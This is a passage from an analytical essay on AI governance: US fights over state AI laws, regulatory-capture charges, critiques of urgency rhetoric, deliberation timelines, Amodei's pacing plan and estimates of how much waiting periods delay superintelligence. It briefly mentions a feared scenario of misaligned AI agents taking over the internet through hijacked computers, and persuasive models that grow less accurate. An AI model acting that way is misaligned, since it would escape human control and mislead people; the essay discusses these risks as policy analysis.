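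The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. It recommended steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, but it did not propose a copyright exemption, so that question stayed with the courts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the copyright argument as an example of a company using the race with China against a particular rule. The argument also left out licensing. Without fair use, American companies could still buy licences, as OpenAI had already done from several publishers, so the dispute was largely about how much they would have to pay.

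#### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a huge budget bill that would stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban said American companies could not stay ahead of China while obeying fifty sets of rules. They had put the ban in a budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority after limited debate. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was there.

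Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei used the short timeline to argue against the ban, writing in the *New York Times* that AI could change the world within two years, so states should not be prevented from acting for ten. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. In the theory's terms, the move failed at the third step because the audience rejected it.

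#### The executive order

Supporters tried again that autumn to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives in full. Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He also wrote that the technological revolution was in its "earliest days", so the order relies on the race and not on a window about to close. In it he directed:

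- the Justice Department to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court
- the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny some broadband money to states that have them
- other agencies to consider withholding grants unless states agree not to enforce such laws
- two federal regulators to look at ways of overriding state rules on disclosure and on the content of AI models' answers
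- presidential advisers to draft a national law for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, on most data-centre matters and on states' own use of AI

This case comes closest to the pattern that critics describe. Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws, and President Trump then used lawsuits and federal money to pressure the states. But the order did not suspend the normal political process, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, judges decide the lawsuits, and Trump still needed Congress to create a national standard.

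#### September 2026

The next dispute began after the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown. Trump conceded that "we can put up guardrails" but said that negative forces were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted to stop Congress from imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Amodei had asked for a slower pace but rejected a pause, so Johnson was arguing against a stronger measure than the slowdown that had started the dispute.

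Two days later Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China, but he also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). These positions are hard to reconcile if the pace of development is what matters, because a voluntary slowdown would help China as much as a compulsory one of the same length. They make more sense if Johnson wanted the companies to set the pace and Congress to stay out of it.

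Other Republicans responded differently to the rivalry with China. *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026) reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, thought Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". People can therefore fear losing to China and still support some rules.

### Who may regulate AI while Congress decides?

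Congress spent much of 2026 on bills that would limit state AI laws while adding federal duties. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

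Even a three-year ban, much shorter than the ten years the Senate had refused, could cover the whole critical window if AI advances as fast as some forecasts suggest. The AI Futures Project expects AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027, and a ban that had begun in January of that year would have lasted until January 2030. The federal rules would then have to be good enough on their own, because no state could fill a gap in time.

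By September, Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

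The administration meanwhile kept up its pressure on the states. In July it published a proposal aimed at state laws it considered ideological, singling out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado had already repealed its rules, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). In August the Justice Department backed xAI in a lawsuit against Minnesota over the state's ban on AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A federal judge refused to block the law, finding that the balance "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

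The Minnesota case shows that a campaign against state AI laws can reach even a ban on fake nudes, which has little bearing on whether the United States or China builds the most capable AI. The case also shows that the courts were still a check. In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, so states that were willing to risk a lawsuit or the loss of federal money continued to make their own.

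### Do safety warnings protect the largest companies?

Opponents of regulation make the opposite charge, that companies exaggerate the danger of AI to obtain rules that suit them. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors.

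Fixed costs are one way this can happen. Suppose every new model needs an outside safety test costing $5 million. That is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 25 per cent for one that earns $20 million. If the rule exempts companies that earn less than $500 million, no covered company pays more than 1 per cent of its annual revenue per test.

The investor Marc Andreessen made this charge in 2023, warning of "a government-protected cartel" built on false claims about risk. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle about American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal alcohol when the shops were shut. Andreessen's interests conflict with those of the large AI companies, since his firm invests in start-ups that would have to follow the rules.

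In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied in a public statement that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from California's new AI safety law. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had also called Amodei's November proposal for wider rules "regulatory capture".

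Vice President JD Vance had made a vaguer version of the charge in September. He found it odd that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and compared their appeals to a Trojan horse. He did not name any company or explain what it would gain (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026), so nobody can test the charge.

Amodei's reply about start-ups is reasonable, but exempting small companies does not remove every advantage that rules could give some developers. If all leading developers have to wait the same number of days between models, the company in front keeps its lead. Strict security rules could make it hard to publish a model's weights, which would hurt developers that give their models away and help those, like Anthropic, that sell access. But a rule that applied only above a certain level of capability would slow the leader first and let others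 catch up. Anthropic, as one of the two leaders, would be among the first companies slowed.

Capture also depends on who controls the tests. If Anthropic's former staff wrote the standard and Anthropic paid the examiners, its competitors would have reason to complain. Government examiners with their own budget would reduce the risk of capture. Legislators can address these objections to particular designs by changing the bill, and the objections are not evidence that the warnings are false.

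### Does talk of imminence leave less room for democratic choice?

Several academic critics argue that, regardless of which companies benefit, repeated talk of an approaching deadline changes what citizens believe they can decide.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, examined 31 English-language texts by prominent commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people who feared a catastrophe and five by critics of both, while three presented several views. They argue that both enthusiasts and pessimists describe a single future that is arriving fast. If only one future is possible, people can adapt to it but cannot choose a different one. Elections and legislatures need time, and an emergency makes taking that time look irresponsible. It also makes the companies, perhaps together with compliant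 politicians, look like the ones who should act, because they seem best equipped to respond.

Part of their case is now less convincing. They argued that confident forecasts lacked a technical basis, citing models that made arithmetic mistakes and struggled with unfamiliar problems, but later models overcame many of these weaknesses. Their argument about democracy still holds, because even a perfect forecast of when AGI will arrive would not determine who should make the decisions about it.

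They chose the texts by hand and studied what commentators wrote, not what happened to legislatures or voters afterwards. Events in the United States suggest that alarm can also bring an issue into politics. Hundreds of state bills followed the release of ChatGPT. In September 2026 the Democrats made Trump's resistance to AI regulation a campaign issue for the midterm elections, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026). A claim of urgency is most likely to reduce democratic choice when it comes with a reason to bypass a vote, as it did with the budget bill and the executive order.

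Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. They argue that people who assume AGI is coming treat it as a fixed constraint on policy rather than an outcome that policy could promote or prevent. The debate then turns to how to align a superintelligence, they say, and fewer people ask which kinds of AI they want and who should build them. Müller and Spielkamp also object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future people, because the product outweighs any present harm.

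They add that warnings about extinction are convenient for AI companies. The companies keep profiting if AI stays under control, and profits won't matter if it doesn't. The warnings also let them appear responsible without answering for present harms. This may explain why executives were comfortable with such warnings in 2023, when they had few consequences. It explains the warnings of 2026 less well, because many came with demands for inspectors, delays and a government veto, which could all cost the companies money.

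Belsunces Gonçalves makes the strongest claim about intent. He argues that promoters benefit from describing AGI as both near and far away, and that this ambiguity "is no accident". Saying AGI is near helps them justify fast investment and light regulation, while saying it is far away protects them from being proved wrong. He gives the example of Sam Altman, who plays down AGI's effects by saying that the world will mostly go on as before, yet assures investors that the returns will come once the technology is ready.

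His evidence consists of public statements and documents, which cannot show what Altman privately believed. Someone who was honestly uncertain might also say different things on different days. The theory is hard to test because hopeful and frightening predictions, and near and distant dates, all count as part of the same hype. The paper also wrongly places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause six days after Altman's Senate testimony, although the letter came out in March and Altman testified in May.

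Together, these three works make a plausible case that claims of imminence are useful to AI companies. But none of them draws on internal emails or interviews with the people it criticises, so they don't show that anyone made such claims to avoid oversight. The lobbying record comes closer because it connects a particular claim to a particular request, but it also doesn't show whether the speaker believed the claim.

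### A useful claim can be sincere, and a sincere one can be wrong

People in this debate often confuse whether a speaker believes a claim, whether the claim helps the speaker, and whether it is true. Any combination of answers is possible. In Yandle's example, the Baptists were sincere and the bootleggers were not, but neither fact shows whether shops should open on Sundays.

| Claim | How it could help the speaker | Evidence that the speaker believes it | What would help show whether it is true |
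|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: without fair use the race is over | Supports its position in copyright lawsuits | Little in public | How much worse models become when companies train them only on licensed data |
| Trump, 2025: state laws threaten American leadership | Pleases companies that want fewer rules | He repeats it often, but has also loosened controls on chip sales to China | Whether developers slow down after a state law takes effect |
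| Amodei, 2026: AI is advancing faster than the safeguards | May burden rivals and improve Anthropic's reputation | Anthropic delayed some of its own work | Tests of what models can do and how well safeguards hold |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026: AI could kill everyone within the decade | Brings public attention | He gave up his job | The same tests, and research into whether people can control more capable AI |

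A claim's usefulness to the person making it affects how much weight a listener should give it. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has an even chance of being true, and a company that profits from the claim would make it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false. Hearing the company make the claim should raise the listener's estimate only to about 51 per cent. The company's word is almost worthless as evidence, but it does not make the claim less likely to be true.

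People who act against their own interests provide better evidence. Suppose an employee has a 30 per cent chance of resigning in protest if AI is very dangerous and a 5 per cent chance if it is not. A resignation should then raise a reader's estimate that AI is very dangerous from 50 per cent to 86 per cent. But people who already fear AI may be more likely to join a company like Anthropic, so some of them would resign even if the danger were small. If the chance of resigning when AI is not very dangerous is 15 per cent instead of 5, the estimate rises only to 67 per cent.

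Several insiders have made sacrifices to give their warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. After leaving Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon told the BBC that people inside AI companies were genuinely afraid, 凤凰网 reported. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

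Sacks and others said that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that favour government controls, but Coxon said he had acted alone. Coordination would not show that he was insincere, because people who sincerely fear a danger often organise with others who share the fear.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing was a smaller sacrifice than resigning, since the signatories kept their jobs, had safety in numbers, and asked for a limit that would apply to both their employers and competitors. Still, many of them probably owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, and it is hard to explain so many signatures as one executive's marketing plan.

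The employees' request also counts against the idea that people invoke urgency mainly to escape oversight, since the employees were asking governments to take a larger role. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues would reply that urgent regulation by experts can shut out the public too. Whether it does depends on which decisions the experts are allowed to make. Few voters want to choose how an AI is tested for dangerous chemistry skills, but they may well want a say in whether companies should be trying to build superintelligence.

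The executives are harder to assess because they have more to gain. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency for powerful models. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and in September 2026 he endorsed a slowdown. He may have changed his mind twice as the evidence changed, or said what suited OpenAI each time. On 16 September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none of the executives calling for restraint had named a model that would be delayed as a result. By the end of November, Anthropic had put off its next large training run by at least six weeks, a real but small sacrifice for a company that warns of losing control of AI.

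In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts tell the state-run *Global Times* that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. They are partly right, since Amodei openly wants democracies to stay ahead. But that doesn't show he is insincere about the danger, because a person can fear both AI and the Chinese government.

### How fast does the public want AI to develop?

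Officials who reject a slowdown and executives who ask for one both speak on behalf of the public. Surveys from 2024 and 2025 give some idea of what people in the United States and Britain wanted:

| Survey | Sample and date | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 American adults, April–May 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go as fast as possible |
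| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Pew Research Center | 5,410 American adults, August 2024 | Whether government will go too far or not far enough in regulating AI | 58% worried more that it would not go far enough |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute | 3,513 British residents, late 2024 | Whether government or regulators should be able to stop the use of an AI product that could cause serious harm | 88% said this was important |

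The wording affects the answers. Gallup's question set speed against "safety" and "data security", which few people oppose, and did not mention China. More people might have chosen speed if they had been told that a rival country would otherwise get ahead. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its survey deserves the same caution as a company's claim about its own product. Pew, which does not campaign for such limits, also found that most people feared too little regulation. It put the same question to 1,013 AI experts, and 56 per cent gave the same answer, so experts and the public differed little on this point.

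All four surveys predate the warnings and resignations of autumn 2026, which may have changed people's minds. They also concern rules in general. Someone who wants the government to keep safety rules may have no view on whether states or Congress should write them, or on how long a company should wait between models.

The results fit poorly with Johnson's view that companies can regulate themselves. The British respondents mostly wanted somebody in authority to have the power to stop a harmful product. A government agency could meet that wish quickly if a legislature created one. The results do not show that people want to deliberate about AI in detail.

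Surveys also don't settle whether the public consented. Trump can reply that he won the 2024 election on a platform that promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, so voters had notice that he would loosen federal rules. But the platform did not mention stopping states from making their own rules, and all but one senator voted against doing so. Until Congress passes a national standard, state law remains the main way for Americans who want tighter rules to get them.

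## Can deliberation be made faster, or the window longer?

Deliberation may take longer than the window, but people can change the length of both. California, for example, passed its AI safety law in less than nine months. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. That is far quicker than the several years Amodei expects Congress to take, though it may still be too slow if AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027.

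### How long does deliberation take?

In deliberation, people hear evidence and argue with others who disagree before they decide. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them briefing papers, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly is a similar group that meets over several months and writes recommendations.

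| Process | Start | End | Total | Time spent deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | Government introduces the bill, 19 March 2020 | Becomes law, 25 March 2020 | 6 days | 3 days of debate |
| California's AI safety law | Wiener introduces the bill, 7 January 2025 | Newsom signs it, 29 September 2025 | Almost 9 months | Hearings and debates across the session |
| Meta's deliberative poll on AI chatbots | Meta announces it, June 2023 | Results, April 2024 | About 9 months | Sessions in October 2023 |
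| Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion | Parliament sets it up, July 2016 | Referendum, 25 May 2018 | 22 months | 5 weekends |
| The European Union's AI Act | Commission proposes it, 21 April 2021 | Enters into force, 1 August 2024 | 39 months | Years of committee work, then 3 days of final talks |

A few days can be enough to change people's minds. In Fishkin's America in One Room, more than 500 registered voters met in Texas from 19 to 22 September 2019. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to come legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent.

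The Irish case shows the separate stages most clearly. Parliament approved the assembly in July 2016, and its 99 citizens first met to discuss abortion in late November. They voted in April 2017 and reported in June. A parliamentary committee studied the report until December, and in May 2018 voters removed the near-total ban on abortion from the constitution. The members deliberated for about ten of the 681 days, or 1.5 per cent of the process. The rest went on recruiting members, finding speakers, writing the report, parliamentary procedure and a national campaign. Some of that time was deliberation too, since ordinary voters were also arguing about the question. Ireland had been debating abortion since before its 1983 referendum, and voters deciding about AI would not have such a long public debate to draw on.

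Much of the organising could happen in advance. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, which chooses topics for randomly selected assemblies, so nobody has to create the institution each time. A country that had already recruited members and written briefing papers could hold ten days of sessions in two weeks. But its members would lose the weeks between meetings that the Irish members had to read and talk to their families.

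Preparation also explains some of the speed of Britain's emergency law. Officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic and could adapt it. The House of Commons still dealt with hundreds of pages in a single day, which left little chance to find mistakes. The EU took much longer over its AI Act, so negotiators were still working on it when ChatGPT appeared about halfway through the process. They added rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal had lacked.

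Congress can also move faster than Amodei suggests when its members mostly agree. In June 2024, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. President Trump signed it 11 months later, in May 2025. However, few companies or voters wanted to defend such images, and rules for the most capable models have much stronger opponents.

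### Asking the public what an AI should do

AI companies have also consulted the public, in some cases within months. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans wrote and voted on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or just under 40 votes each, which is less than an hour's work. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and used it to train a small model. Roughly half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

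This was quick partly because it involved little deliberation. Participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, and Anthropic decided which statements to combine and what to do with the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said it had taken one principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people.

OpenAI announced a similar programme in May 2023, giving ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to influence AI's behaviour. The teams reported in January 2024, less than eight months later. This makes it hard for a company to argue that it has no time to ask the public about a chatbot's values. But these companies were free to ignore the answers, and giving the public a binding say would probably take longer, because people would argue harder over who took part and how the organisers worded the questions.

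### Can AI speed up the discussion?

The best-known experiment on AI-assisted deliberation is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in the journal *Science* in October 2024. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
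2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the winner of a simulated election.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements also gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than the dissenters' share of the group.

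The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so a 56 per cent preference does not show that the system is better than a skilled facilitator. The participants never spoke to each other. The system did not check whether what they wrote was true, and a group can agree on something foolish.

A larger exercise followed in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Over about a month, nearly 8,000 residents submitted almost 4,000 ideas for the city's future and cast more than a million votes on them. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise the responses. Without it, officials would have needed weeks to read everything, or would have read only a sample. Like Anthropic's exercise, though, this was mostly voting.

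People may not want a machine in this role. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to take part in a deliberation run by AI, and more likely to expect a poor discussion. An AI mediator could also manipulate participants. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company that supplied the mediator for a debate about regulating AI would have a conflict of interest.

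Even a perfect AI mediator would save little time by itself. If it had cut the Irish sessions from ten days to none, the whole process would have been 1.5 per cent shorter. AI could save more time by drafting briefing papers, summarising thousands of submissions, or helping to write the report, which took the Irish assembly about two months. It could not shorten a referendum campaign or make a parliamentary majority agree. Faster deliberation would therefore depend mainly on changes to recruitment, procedure and deadlines.

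### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

The other way to make time is to slow the technology. In September 2026, Amodei set out three steps for doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They don't have to happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outsiders such as METR continuing access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
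- Coordination among democracies: companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without government support.
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Rivals and governments are more likely to believe a company's promise to wait if outsiders can see whether it is waiting, though evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves.

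Amodei hoped these steps would gain the extra year or two he wanted for alignment work and public deliberation. He feared in particular that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Counting from September 2026, that means between March and September 2027.

He gave no calculation for the year or two, which Lifland considers far too short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. A year or two might still be enough to debate and pass a law, which is a more modest goal.

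In the November essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new leading model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory. The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The fifth is pacing, which would include letting the government block models whose capabilities have outrun their safeguards. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, which would keep open the faster route that California took.

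Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, and a government agency could extend that wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that it could grow over time. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

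### Why a six-week delay gains only two or three days

Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the same delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

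The numbers measure different things. Amodei compares six weeks with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while the AI Futures Project asks how much later AI will become dangerous. Most of the work leading to that point continues while the training run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers still look for better algorithms with the help of the models they already have, and the run can use whatever they have found by the time it begins.

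The company loses six weeks of help from the new model. Suppose that model would make research 6 per cent faster than the current one does. A 42-day delay would then set research back by 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. This calculation is much cruder than the project's model, but it gives a similar answer for the same basic reason, which is that the old model is nearly as useful as the new one. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set research back by 42 days.

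The gain could also be zero if OpenAI was going to reach the dangerous capabilities first, because delaying Anthropic would not change that date. But Anthropic postponed the run mainly to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, and six weeks may be enough for real progress on both. Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to a comment on StanislavKrym's post, which could slow its progress more than postponing the run does.

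### How much time would the waiting periods gain?

Waiting periods gain more time than a single postponement because a company would repeat them with every new model. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, but they gain much less time than that. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

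They used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones:

| Wait before a new model may help with research | Delay to AI that can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
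| 60 days | about 2 months for waits of 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for waits of 60–90 days | 126 days |

A simple example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the speed of AI research is proportional to the capability of the AI doing it, and doubles every six months when companies use each model as soon as it is ready. If they instead wait two months before using each model, researchers always work with AI that is about 17 per cent less capable than the newest. Research then runs at 83 per cent of its potential speed, so each doubling takes 7.3 months (6 ÷ 0.83). Three doublings take almost 22 months instead of 18, a delay of just under four months.

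In the same example, gaining a full year would require a wait of more than seven months. Amodei's proposed agency could order a wait that long, but the 60 to 90 days he initially proposes falls well short of the "extra year or two" that he said would greatly reduce the risk.

Even these estimated gains are optimistic, because Lifland assumes that the waits begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades. The estimates also come from the same model of takeoff, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right.

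The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. If researchers need chips for their experiments, a cap slows the whole loop, including work with older models. The group also argues that the American government could already require companies to pace development "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". If so, a temporary slowdown could begin before the legislation that would make it permanent, and give legislators time to write it.

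### Plan A, a delay of ten years

The group's own plan aims for far more time than any of these measures. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a future in which the United States and China intervene to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast of what the governments will do.

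In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They find the existing chips, mostly in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Then they move nearly all chips to licensed sites, where each side's inspectors can monitor the other.

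Both countries continue developing AI under a shared limit on capability, which they raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment for several years. People also debate what values more powerful AI should have, and whether it should obey governments. The two countries allow superintelligence only after that, around 2040.

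Plan A would be the first plan in the debate to leave time for something like a long reflection, though the public would have a decade to deliberate about superintelligence rather than centuries. But a few people in two governments would first have to decide who controls AI in the meantime. In Alexander's account, other countries eventually join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers, with access to the AI and a share of the wealth but little power over the rules.

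The timetable already looks late. When the group wrote the scenario, it could imagine an agreement in 2029 arriving just in time, but since November it has expected AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027. Lifland proposes that the United States pause first and negotiate during the pause.

### What could go wrong with a long delay?

#### Cheating

Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Nobody has tried this, and the figure depends on good customer records and cooperative companies. The remaining 1.5 per cent could be used to train a secret military AI. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan's delay ends when it does.

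*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) gives some independent support. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It finds much weaker prospects for verifying rules on small devices such as weapons, where governments would resist inspection. Governments could therefore check a rule on training large models long before they could check one on autonomous drones.

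No finished equipment for monitoring the data centres exists yet. Alexander expects it to take one to two years to build, so starting in December 2026 would make it ready between late 2027 and late 2028. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants to begin now. Its *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a public-private consortium to build prototypes, prizes for new methods and one fully verifiable data centre. These steps would be useful even if no agreement followed, and they would remove one excuse for not negotiating.

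#### Collapse of the agreement

Governments may also abandon the deal openly. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. He concludes that the countries should do what they need to within a decade or so and not rely on a permanent halt. China might accept the deal because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Americans who value their lead might refuse for the same reason.

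Measures that the United States takes alone avoid this problem but allow less delay. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks this is enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States can also hold China back in other ways, such as stricter chip controls. A four-month delay fits within that lead, but a delay of a year or two probably doesn't, unless the chip controls work very well or China slows down too.

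#### Lost benefits

Delaying AI could lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei lost his father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would mean about six million more deaths. That is a serious objection to delay, and it would be decisive if AI carried no risk of a far larger disaster. But six million is less than a thousandth of the world's population, so a year's delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one tenth of a percentage point.

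Delaying superintelligence also need not delay every benefit by the same amount. Under Plan A, AI as good as the best human scientists works on medicine from the mid-2030s, and Alexander imagines a cure for cancer in 2035. A waiting period would restrict only a new model's use in AI research, so a company could still sell the model to hospitals. Even the scenario's slow path is very fast. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Society would need to deliberate about that too, with less time than the 2040 date suggests.

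#### Hardware piling up

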